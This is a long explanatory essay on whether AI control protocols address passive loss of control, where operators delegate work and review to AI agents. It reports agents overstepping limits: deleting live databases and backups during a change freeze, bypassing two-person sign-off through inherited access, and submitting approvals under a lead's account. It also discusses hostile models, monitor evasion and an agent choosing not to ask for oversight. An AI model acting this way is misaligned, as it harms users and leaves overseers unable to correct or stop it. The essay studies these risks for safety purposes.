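# Do AI control protocols address loss of control through voluntary delegation?

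## What does it mean to lose control of AI by delegating to it?

One of the main risks that researchers and governments discuss about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is loss of control, in which people become unable to oversee, correct or stop AI systems. In the best-known version, a system resists its overseers. In a less familiar version, people give up control through voluntary delegation, which means choosing to hand work, review or decisions to AI. They hand over work because AI is fast and cheap, then hand over the checking of that work because checking is slow and their competitors do without it. Eventually, nobody can take back either the work or the checking.

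A control scheme combines monitoring and containment to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. It relies on an operator, the person or organisation that runs the system and decides how to oversee it, who wants the oversight to work. What such a scheme can do about delegation depends on what people lose when they delegate too much.

### Active and passive loss of control

The International AI Safety Report (2025), written by 96 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Later researchers have adopted these definitions.

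In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human oversight by their own behaviour, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or by making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, humans stop exercising oversight, or can no longer exercise it, because they have delegated too much. The 2025 report describes three routes to the passive kind:

- The system's decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or for anyone to have much reason to attempt it. Someone who has to approve a thousand changes an hour can at best sample them.
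- People trust the system's decisions so strongly that oversight seems needless, and nothing requires them to look. Behind this route lies a body of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends without checking it.
- Competition rewards companies or governments for delegating more than they would otherwise choose, because delegation keeps them ahead of a rival.

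Competition differs from the other causes because an operator under competitive pressure may distrust the system and be able to check its work, yet still not check it. Neither better explanations of the system's decisions nor a warning against complacency would help in that case.

After distinguishing active from passive loss of control, the International AI Safety Report of 2025 devotes the rest of its discussion to the active kind, which is debated more often. It lists the passive kind among the evidence gaps as having had particularly little study. A footnote in the International AI Safety Report (2026) limits that report's chapter on loss of control to the active kind. The chapter covers whether AI systems have the capabilities to undermine control, whether they have a propensity to use them, and whether their surroundings give them the opportunity. It mentions commercial pressure to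 skimp on safeguards, but as something that could give a misbehaving system that opportunity.

The footnote refers readers interested in passive loss of control to a chapter on human autonomy, which partly covers it. The evidence there is about individuals. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both findings are relevant to whether a person can still oversee an AI system. Neither chapter examines organisations that drop a review step as a matter of policy while their staff are still skilled and alert.

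*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) has a narrower scope still and expressly excludes passive and delegated pathways. The review grades 19 empirical studies of eight properties that would help a system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. It rates loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. All eight properties belong to the AI system, so the grade would stay the same even if a company let every review step lapse.

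*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) has the same emphasis. It proposes seven warning signs, from scheming to drifting behaviour, and defines loss of control as starting when a system diverges from its authorised constraints. Under this definition, an operator who authorises everything cannot lose control, because the system has no constraints to diverge from.

Uuk and colleagues explain their focus by arguing that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That seems right, but it doesn't address how hard recovery is when the system would accept correction and no one is left who could correct it.

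### One agent, four checkpoints

An AI agent, as defined in the 2025 report, is a general-purpose AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. A software team that runs a hotel-booking site might ask an agent to add a feature that lets customers change a reservation. The agent writes a plan, edits files and runs commands to carry it out, submits the finished code for inclusion in the team's shared codebase, and releases the new version to customers.

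A checkpoint is a point at which work stops until a human has reviewed it and decided whether it can continue. The team starts with four checkpoints, where someone must approve the plan, each consequential action, the submitted code and the release. Because people review each step before it takes effect, they can stop the agent by refusing approval, and there is seldom anything to undo. However, the work is often delayed while it waits for approval.

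Checkpoints of this kind are often settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing whose agents run in one of three modes: in "assist" they only propose changes, in "approve" they ask before riskier actions, and in "autopilot" they act without confirmation. Switching from "assist" to "autopilot" requires no new model and no misbehaviour. How much autonomy people give agents seems to depend a good deal on personal habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, found that this autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities.

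In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 documented incidents and concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how much an agent completes between points of human involvement, as well as on the underlying model. The incidents come from public repositories, so they show what can go wrong when each checkpoint is missing, but not how common each failure is.

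Suppose the team first stops approving the agent's individual actions, because these approvals interrupt most often. It still reads the plan beforehand and the code afterwards, but it no longer sees actions in between that leave no mark in the code, such as deleting a file or changing a database. The agent can take many actions between those two reviews. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI laboratory where the number of actions between human checkpoints grows with the duration of the task.

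Someone could watch the agent at work and step in, but they would have to stop it before it does damage. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that, during a routine task, deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in roughly nine seconds. Written prohibitions are a weak substitute for a checkpoint because the agent may violate them. Another agent, from the company Replit, deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes.

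Some actions have also become harder for the team to undo than others. It can restore earlier code as long as it keeps the old versions, but it can restore a database only if a backup survives. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among the task characteristics that should govern how to delegate. Drafting an email is reversible, for example, but sending one to an outsider is not. Many teams would not even have a list of what to reverse, since only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions.

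**Without approval of the plan.** The team now states a goal and doesn't learn how the agent chose to reach it until the code arrives. For most changes this does little harm, because a reviewer can still reject the code, and the team loses only some time and computing power. But the team has given up a decision about what the software should do, as well as a check on the agent. If the agent lets customers change a reservation by cancelling the old booking and making a new one, the reviewer will ask whether the code does that correctly, but may not ask whether customers should lose the old price. The team would have faced that question when reviewing the plan.

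**When the team no longer approves the code**, changes enter the shared codebase without a person having read them. The team can still try out the new version before customers get it and hold back the release, but it judges the software by how it behaves, which doesn't reveal some faults. For example, an agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with inverted logic that admitted the people it should have blocked. According to Wang and colleagues, nothing in the building or publishing process caught the error, more than 170 applications shipped with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The team can still remove a faulty change, but this gets harder once later changes that nobody has read either depend on it.

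An automated monitor would fit naturally here. This is software, usually an AI model, that checks an agent's actions and blocks or flags some of them. In the example, it would read each submission, pass most of them and send the doubtful ones to a person. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation of four widely used coding tools and found that they differ on whether a person must act before the code goes in. Two require it, one only recommends it, and one describes an agent that approves changes below a risk threshold that a human has set once. A team with a monitor keeps some power to stop bad code, but no person has judged the changes that the monitor passes.

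When the team doesn't have to approve a release, the agent's finished work goes straight to customers. The team sees the results in error logs, sales figures and complaints. It can shut the agent down, cancel its access and restore the previous version, but it can't undo what the faulty version has already done to other people. Those people never dealt with the agent, and they may be the first to notice the fault.

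A team can also lose a checkpoint that it believes it still has. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of a financial-technology start-up that required someone other than the author to review each change. Of the 263 changes made under that rule, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual two-person sign-off. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Farrag and Saber point out that even a genuine approval records only that someone with authority approved a change, not what that person understood.

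### Delegating without losing control

The booking team has not necessarily lost control of its agent, even though all four checkpoints are gone. Delegation is an ordinary part of running an organization. Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as allocating tasks together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. A manager who delegates this way to a competent colleague has not lost control of the department.

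The difference is whether the team can take the work back. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that when an AI agent acts inside someone's online account, the account holder must be able to end its authority by cancelling its credentials and halting whatever it has queued up. If the account holder can't do this effectively, the arrangement begins to resemble a transfer of the account.

The booking team needs more than an off switch to take the work back. Suppose it has kept its backups, employs two engineers who know the codebase, and prepares one release by hand every few months. It has then delegated nearly all the work without losing control of any of it. Now suppose instead that those engineers left a year ago, no one on the staff has read the code written since, and customers will go elsewhere if the daily improvements stop. The agent's settings are the same and the off switch still works,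 but the team cannot run the site without the agent or tell it what to do differently. This is passive loss of control, and it can happen even when the agent does only what the team asked.

The 2025 definitions treat control as an ability, yet they say passive loss of control can consist of people no longer *exercising* oversight. A team that could oversee an AI but doesn't still has the ability. The sensible reading is that passive loss starts when people stop overseeing the AI and is complete when they can no longer resume. The interval between the two may be short, because the ability weakens with disuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to AI agents what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less prepared its human operator is to step in.

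Control also comes in degrees, and particular people or groups hold it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. On their account, the booking team can lose control of its code while the company that employs it still controls whether to offer bookings. They also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, which fits the team whose engineers have left.

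Their definition covers so much, including courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, that under it loss of control has existed for a long time, as they acknowledge. The narrower definition of 2025 is more useful for a single operator and its agent. The broader one is more useful for a whole society, where the concern is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the roles that gave them influence. In that situation, each company might be able to take its own work back from AI while people as a whole could not.

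## What do control protocols assume about the model and its operator?

Control protocols assume that the agent may resist and that the people who run it want to stay in charge. The hotel-booking team's situation was different, because it lost control of its site although its agent never resisted anyone.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines control as monitoring a system once it exists and intervening where needed, so that it behaves as desired. More than 100 people from companies, governments and universities contributed to the document, which warns that other authors define its terms differently. The International AI Safety Report, for example, treats control as an ability, which a team can keep for a while without using. Under the Consensus definition, control is an activity, so it ends when people stop monitoring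 and intervening.

### Why plan for a hostile model?

A model is misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's two planned lines of defence against misalignment. The developer first tries to build an aligned model, then adds security measures, such as monitoring and limits on access, which can reduce harm "even if the model is misaligned". Control protocols belong to the second line. Their designers suppose that the model is hostile, meaning it would do serious harm given the chance, and ask whether the protocol would still work.

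The designers don't have to believe that the model is hostile. They make the assumption because nobody can yet verify that it isn't.

Part of the difficulty is that a model can earn good training scores for the wrong reasons. The International AI Safety Report describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers could not have detected this from its training scores, because going to the coin and going to the spot had always earned the same reward. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

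Testing a finished model can expose a bad tendency, but a pass doesn't prove that the tendency is absent, and models now often recognise that they are being tested. Researchers also look for signs of deception in a model's internal computations, though Casper and Mindermann consider it unclear how much practical value this adds. A mathematical proof of good behaviour would be better than either, but according to the International AI Safety Report, such proofs do not scale to large models and assume that a model will meet the same conditions in use as in testing.

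So the hostile model is a severe case, something like the load an engineer designs a bridge to bear, and it doesn't have to be a forecast. This is useful in practice because experts disagree widely about how likely AI systems are to undermine human control. An operator whose scheme holds against a hostile model doesn't need to know which experts are right.

Control protocols treat the model as possibly untrustworthy, but if the overseer is also an AI model, someone has to trust the overseer. Casper and Mindermann call it a core research gap that nobody has verified the alignment of overseer AIs either.

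### What the operator has to do

The assumption about the operator is easier to miss, because it sits inside the definition of control. If a system is to behave "as desired", someone has to have the desire, and someone has to do the intervening. Spelled out, the operator has to meet five conditions:

1. It routes the agent's work through the scheme.
2. It pays for the scheme.
3. It has someone read the flags, which are the actions that the monitor marks as doubtful.
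4. It lets that person stop the work.
5. It keeps doing all this when a rival does not.

The first assumption is that the operator routes work through the protocol, because a protocol covers only the work that passes through it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends that kill switches and other critical safeguards run separately from the agent, where the agent can't tamper with them. This prevents the agent from disconnecting the safeguards, but the operator can still start a second agent outside them. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this at AI companies, since these companies use their most capable models internally first and, as Casper and Mindermann point out, without external oversight.

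A control protocol can make an agent less useful as well as require more computing power, because some safeguards work by taking abilities away from the agent. Sandboxing, for example, prevents an agent from acting directly on the outside world. The International AI Safety Report rates it as effective, but notes that operators can't always use it where the job requires the agent to act in the world. If the booking team's agent can't touch the live site, a person has to handle releases.

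Control protocols also assume that someone has time to review the flagged actions. Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions a day and the monitor flags one in a hundred. At five minutes each, reviewing those 50 flags would take an engineer more than four hours a day. The team might give this job to another AI model, as leading developers increasingly do, even for safety evaluations. Casper and Mindermann warn that the developers' staff may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself.

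Reading the flags achieves little if the reader can't stop the work. Developers have thought a lot about how to prevent agents from blocking a shutdown. In its guidance on agents, for instance, OpenAI says that an agent must be architecturally incapable of interfering with a user's attempt to shut it down. This is useful against a hostile agent, but a manager may instead be the one who blocks the shutdown, to avoid delaying a release.

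The condition about rivals concerns whether the other four last. A company can meet those four and abandon them months later because a competitor is releasing products faster without them.

Casper and Mindermann report that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and they conclude that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Their incidents include chatbots that harmed vulnerable users and abusive image generation, so they don't measure how often operators of agents drop a control scheme. They are still some evidence that operators often don't use the safeguards available to them.

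### Four cases

Suppose the booking team has an automated monitor check the agent's actions and block the worst ones, limits the agent to the systems it needs, and has an engineer read the flags, with authority to halt the work. How well this works depends on the team as well as the model.

**With a hostile model and a willing team**, the scheme works as its designers intended. The agent tries to copy customers' card details, the monitor blocks the attempt, and the engineer halts the agent. The team avoids the harm and also learns that its model is hostile, which may matter more. But the scheme doesn't make the model less hostile, and no one can guarantee that the monitor will catch every attempt. The International AI Safety Report still describes AI control as a nascent field.

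**If the model is well behaved and the team is willing**, the team's daily experience may be much the same. The team can't verify the model's alignment, so it doesn't know which of these two cases it is in and has to pay for the scheme in both. The scheme protects it against accidents and against outsiders who try to misuse the agent. But its log shows few problems, which is hard to interpret because the model may be fine or the monitor may be missing something. Either way, a scheme that has blocked almost nothing in a year looks like a waste of money, and the team may become less willing to keep it.

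The worst combination is a hostile model and an unwilling team. The International AI Safety Report says the risk from a deployment depends on how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI system can access and what it has permission to do. The operator usually decides all three. If the booking team, for convenience, gives its agent the customer database, the payment system and the right to release code, a hostile agent doesn't have to seize them, and voluntary delegation leads directly to active loss of control.

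However, unwillingness comes in degrees. A team that has stopped reading flags may leave the monitor running, and the monitor will still block some actions. The automated parts of a scheme will probably outlast the human ones because they don't take up anyone's attention, but they provide no protection if the team removes the whole scheme.

The remaining case, passive loss of control, combines a well-behaved model with an unwilling team. There is no attack to stop. A monitor that is still running will catch an occasional accident, but restoring the entire protocol wouldn't bring back the engineers who left. Human review might have slowed the team's loss of knowledge a little, because people who investigate flags learn something about the system. But they would mostly learn about the actions the monitor flagged, which are not a representative sample of what the system does.

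### Does protection against a hostile model cover a careless one?

A defender of control has a good answer to part of this. If a protocol holds against the most hostile model, no model running under it can do more harm than the operator is prepared to accept. That limit also applies to careless models, so the operator is protected against blunders without having to predict them.

This argument succeeds for harmful actions that the monitor checks. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database and backups didn't need a motive to do so. A scheme that could stop a saboteur from deleting them would also have stopped that agent, because the deletion is the same action in both cases. The margin of safety should be wider with a careless model, because it isn't trying to get past the monitor. Consistent with this, the International AI Safety Report finds that monitoring and similar measures prevent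 many kinds of unintentional harm but are weaker against deliberate attacks.

But the argument depends on what H counts. If H counts stolen data and deleted databases, the limit B does not cover a team's loss of understanding of its own software.

Control protocols assume a fixed operator. Their limit on harm holds only while the team runs the protocol as its designers intended, so harm depends on both the model m and the operator o, and should be written H(m, o). A limit that holds for every model under a willing operator doesn't carry over to an unwilling one. The operator's behaviour also depends on the model's. Overseers have reason to stay alert when an agent keeps causing trouble and to relax when it has done excellent work for a year, so the best-behaved model may end up with the weakest oversight.

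A hostile model might also do excellent work for a year, so it seems that a scheme that held against hostile models would have to handle that case. To do so, it would have to constrain the operator as well as the model, and monitoring and containing the model doesn't constrain the operator.

### Harm from permitted actions

Suppose the booking agent submits 40 changes a day, all of them correct, and the monitor rightly passes every one. After 250 working days, the codebase contains 10,000 changes that no person has read, and nobody on the team can explain how refunds work. The monitor had no reason to block any particular change, because each was harmless on its own. The harm comes from the accumulation of unread changes and the staff's loss of understanding over that time.

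In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply to AI a hazard analysis method from safety engineering that looks for dangerous interactions between the parts of a system as well as for broken parts. They stress that every AI in a system may behave exactly as trained and still contribute to a hazard. The companion report on agents in Casper and Mindermann describes a similar limit in the controls it recommends. These controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that function exactly as engineered while pursuing misaligned goals. They also don't rule out harm that spreads through society to people who had nothing to do with the agent.

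*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how permitted work could gradually weaken control inside an AI company, even if the model has no covert aims of its own. The paper reviews a safety case from Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. DeepMind's safety case addressed the danger that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro might covertly pursue its own aims.

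On this route, a team begins by using AI for low-risk jobs such as unit tests and documentation. The model does them well, so the team gives it more autonomy and checks it less. The team then gives it tasks that senior engineers used to do, at first under supervision. Eventually the model writes most of the new software, or carries out large parts of the company's AI research. To control a system, people have to understand its state and be able to intervene when it departs from its task. The reviewers argue that as this understanding shrinks, control declines "even if the model remains aligned". The organisation can no longer tell when something has gone wrong, and its safety systems no longer fit a codebase that nobody fully understands. The only capability this route strictly requires is the ability to act autonomously, which developers build in on purpose.

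The reviewers consider this highly plausible where robust oversight is lacking, and they point to similar drift in industries with decades of experience managing serious hazards. They conducted their hazard analysis as outsiders, so it describes how control could decline at Google but doesn't establish that it has.

The scenario is awkward because it closely resembles recommended practice. The companion report on agents favours "graduated autonomy", in which operators relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. This is probably sensible for the agent's side of the problem, but a record of reliability doesn't show whether the staff could still take over, and their ability to do so may fall while the record improves. The record may also overstate the agent's reliability. If the agent worked under four checkpoints, its good results were partly due to the reviewers,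 so they are weaker evidence of what it would do alone.

A control protocol could track how much has been delegated in total, for example by measuring how much of the code a person has read. This would not be very hard technically. But someone would still have to decide how much unread code is too much, and then stop the agent when it reaches that limit, even if its latest change was good.

### One layer against one threat

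Researchers who work on control can fairly reply that they designed it as one layer against one threat. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on the first two. Casper and Mindermann treat control as one of four areas of work, alongside risk assessment, safer development and societal resilience. In defence in depth, no single layer has to be complete because there are others behind it, so control isn't defective just because it fails to address a threat it wasn't designed for.

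This is a convincing defence of control research, but it leaves open which layer deals with delegation. Casper and Mindermann count passively ceding control as a form of loss of control, and they warn that a developer who delegates oversight to AI may lose track of how its own risk management works. They propose further study and informed discussion of gradual loss of control across society. They also ask for basic measures of how much research AI has taken over at AI companies, and for ways to let outside authorities see what the companies run internally. Both would help people notice excessive delegation, but wouldn't by themselves make anyone stop. The document leaves policy research out of its scope.

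Defence in depth works best when the layers fail for different reasons, but many layers of a control protocol depend on the same operator. A company that drops human review to save time has the same reason to shorten its testing and reduce its monitoring, so one change of priorities can weaken several layers at once. A second monitor doesn't protect against this if the same person can switch off both.

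## Why do people who want oversight stop exercising it?

An operator who still cares about safety can drop a checkpoint because every check takes someone's time today, while the harm it might prevent is rare and may fall on somebody else. A team that weighs this tradeoff honestly for each check in turn can still end up with no checks.

### What one check is worth

Suppose an engineer on the hotel-booking team has to decide whether to read an action before the agent takes it. Reading it pays if

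(chance of harm) × (chance of catching it) × (loss) > cost of checking.

Suppose one in a thousand of an AI's actions is harmful, a harmful action costs the team $2,000, a reviewer would catch nine in ten harmful actions, and reading each action takes 50 cents' worth of her time. Checking an action is worth 0.001 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $1.80 on average, which is more than the 50 cents it costs, so she checks it.

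The team then installs an automated monitor that also catches 90% of harmful actions, independently of her. Because the monitor works, only one action in 10,000 is now harmful and gets past it, which makes her check worth $0.18. Each check still costs 50 cents, so she stops checking.

Without any checks, the team would lose an average of $2.00 per action. It would lose $0.20 with either the engineer or the monitor alone, and $0.02 with both. Replacing the engineer with the monitor therefore saved the team time but left its risk unchanged.

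The answer also depends on whose losses the team counts. Suppose a harmful action costs the team $2,000 and its customers and other outsiders another $18,000. Even with the monitor running, the engineer's check is then worth 0.0001 × 0.9 × $20,000 = $1.80 to society, well above its cost, but the team counts only its own 18 cents of that benefit.

A more reliable model has the same effect as a monitor. With these figures, and no monitor, the check is no longer worth doing once fewer than one action in 3,600 is harmful. Nobody knows the true rate, and people tend to judge it by what they have seen. An engineer who reads 1,000 actions at the original rate has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones. With the monitor in place, that chance is about 90%. An engineer who has approved 1,000 actions without seeing a harmful one can naturally conclude that there are none to find.

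The engineer's chance of catching harm can also fall. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who answer one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also report that experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review their actions, and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through. In the example, if the engineer catches fewer than one in four harmful actions, her check is worth less than 50 cents even without a monitor.

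### Paying someone to stay alert

So far we have treated the engineer and the team as one decision-maker. In practice, she does the work of reading, while the company bears the loss and can't easily see how carefully she reads.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, calculate what it would cost to keep a reviewer checking an AI's work. In their model, the AI makes an error with probability p, and the reviewer is more likely to catch it if she puts in more effort. Suppose the company pays her a bonus R for every correct result. Her effort changes the result only if the AI has made an error, so a little more effort raises her expected bonus in proportion to R × p. If p falls to a tenth of its value, R must rise tenfold to motivate the same effort. Yin and colleagues prove that, for simple bonuses like this, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion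 to 1/p.

More elaborate bonuses don't solve the problem. Under any rule that pays only for observed accuracy, including random spot checks and rewards for a high average, the payment needed to keep an overseer checking still grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection, though it may grow more slowly. The proposed remedy is to plant errors, so that the overseer's reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI fails by itself.

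The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier called this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager facing it may delay adopting better AI, rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. Relying entirely on the AI is presumably the easiest of these to defend to a board.

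These results assume that the reviewer cares only about pay and effort. Engineers often take pride in their work too, and some would review carefully without extra pay. But a company that relies on this pride does so without measuring it or paying for it.

### The Oversight Game

If people can't check everything, they could check only when the agent has doubts. Overman and Bayati (2025) study this arrangement in *The Oversight Game*, explicitly with passive loss of control in mind. They add a simple layer around a finished agent without retraining it. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the layer either acts on it or asks the human. At the same moment, the human chooses to trust or oversee.

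| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

In the most developed version, both players receive the same reward. They lose some of it if an unsafe action goes ahead, and a little each time the agent asks or the human oversees. In one experiment, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. In a single decision, asking and overseeing together would therefore be worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeded 0.2/50, or one in 250. This is the same as the engineer's calculation, except that the two players have to reach the answer together.

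The main guarantee is that if the agent does better by acting in a situation where it used to ask, the human can't be worse off as a result, provided two conditions hold.

The first is that the interaction is a *Markov potential game*, meaning that there is one shared quantity, the potential, and whenever either player alone changes strategy, that player's gain equals the change in the potential. The second is the *ask-burden assumption* that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

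With both assumptions in place, the proof is short. Each player's value is the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the other player does. When the agent switches from asking to acting, its own remainder stays the same, so if the agent gains, the potential must have risen. The human's value changes by that rise plus any change in the human's remainder. Under the ask-burden assumption that remainder can't fall, so the human's value can't fall either.

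If the two players have identical rewards, both conditions hold automatically, but the guarantee is then nearly a truism, because whatever is good for the agent is by definition good for the human. Overman and Bayati also show that if each player's private reward differs from the shared one by at most κ per step, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the current one. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 400κ, so a small difference of interest could add up over a long task.

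The ask-burden assumption is the most worrying one here. Answering the agent's questions keeps an engineer in practice and teaches her what is in the codebase. If these benefits are large enough, the guarantee fails, and the agent could leave her worse off by no longer asking, even though this would save everyone time on each decision.

A second result is that if some pair of strategies never lets an unsafe action through, then one such pair minimizes the burden of oversight, and neither player can reduce that burden alone without giving up safety. But the players may not find that pair. If the human always trusts, asking lowers the agent's payoff without changing what happens, so the agent should always act. If the agent always acts, overseeing likewise lowers the human's payoff without changing what happens. Neither can improve matters alone, however large the penalty for harm, because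 it takes both of them to stop an action.

In the experiments, the players avoided this trap. One experiment used a simulated grid where the agent's learned route ran through three patches of lava that had not been there in training. As the two players learned, unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the intervention rate fell from about 50% to 28.2%. A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handles tools such as email and payments. A language model played both the human and the agent. It doesn't get bored the way an engineer does, so the experiment doesn't test whether boredom weakens oversight. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

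The Oversight Game also depends on an agent willing to ask. Overman and Bayati deliberately rule out a human override when the agent acts, to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible. A checkpoint stops the work whether or not the agent sees a reason to stop, but in the game the agent decides, so a hostile agent could choose never to ask. The game therefore suits a cooperative agent and a busy human, while a control scheme assumes almost the opposite.

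Even a cooperative agent may keep quiet if it expects the human to approve the action anyway. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information to the game. In one example, a chief executive without technical training supervises a coding agent. The agent wants to rewrite the login system and has found a hidden fault that the change would expose. The executive knows only that such changes turn out badly 30% of the time. A good change gains 430 and a bad one loses 840, so the expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and the executive would approve the change if asked. Asking lowers the payoff and wouldn't change the decision, so the agent doesn't ask, and the faulty change goes ahead.

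In this example, oversight places no burden on the executive. It fails because the executive doesn't treat the agent's question as a warning. If both sides understood that the agent asks only when it has found a problem, the executive would stop the change, and the pair would be better off on average. An agent that asks permission for everything makes that understanding hard to establish, which is another drawback of too many approval requests.

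### When review becomes the slowest step

Each check takes a reviewer's time and also delays the work that is waiting for it. As AI gets faster, the same delay holds up more work, even if the reviewer works exactly as before.

Suppose a feature takes the booking team eight days to build and two days to review. Dropping review would cut the total from ten days to eight, making the team 1.25 times as fast. Few managers would take that risk for so little. Now suppose AI makes building 20 times as fast, cutting it to 0.4 days and the total to 2.4. Dropping review would now make the team six times as fast. Review still takes two days and catches the same faults, but it now takes up five-sixths of the schedule instead of a fifth.

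This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If a share p of a job can run N times as fast and the rest can't, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

Here p is 0.8 and N is 20, which gives a speed-up of about 4.2. While the team keeps two days of review, it can never work more than five times as fast as it originally did, however fast the AI becomes. The temptation to drop review also grows as the AI gets faster. If building becomes 100 times as fast, the team would work 26 times as fast without review as with it.

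*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to human judgement in general, treating the share of a task that is new to the AI as the part that can't be sped up. Adding agents doesn't help with that part, because a person has to think it through. The team could use the extra agents to build more routine features at once, but each feature would still need two days of review. An agent that finishes a feature every 0.4 days produces five in the time one reviewer needs to review one.

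There is good evidence that this happens in software companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work records from 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached the firms' final output, and Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that a November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

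On average, the reviewers in these figures seem to have been working harder, which doesn't fit a simple story in which firms drop review as soon as it gets in the way. The study does establish that reviewers are under pressure, and managers feel it too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in the first result and perhaps in the second.

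A team can also shorten the queue by hiring reviewers, asking for smaller changes, or giving reviewers better tools. If it cut review to one day, the total would be 1.4 days, and dropping review would still make the team 3.5 times as fast. These measures weaken the incentive to drop review, but the next improvement in the AI restores some of it.

### Two firms that would both rather keep review

A manager might accept the slower schedule if customers would wait. Suppose two booking firms each choose whether to keep human review. The numbers below are each firm's profits after paying for its own accidents, with the first firm's listed first.

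| | Second firm keeps review | Second firm drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First firm drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first firm earns more by dropping review, whatever the second firm does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the second firm keeps review, and 2 instead of 1 if the second firm drops it. The second firm is in the same position, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms drop review and earn 2 each, although both would have preferred both keeping it and earning 3 each.

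Better information about the risks wouldn't help these managers, since they already know everything in the table. A promise to each other wouldn't help either, because only something like a legal penalty would change the profits.

Firms compete more than once, so they may be able to sustain review. Suppose each firm keeps review until the other drops it, then drops its own for good. Dropping review first gains a firm 1 now and costs it 1 in every later round, so both should keep review as long as they value the next round's profit at half of this round's or more. But this works only if each firm can tell whether the other has dropped review. Customers and rivals can see how often a site adds features, but not whether anybody read the code.

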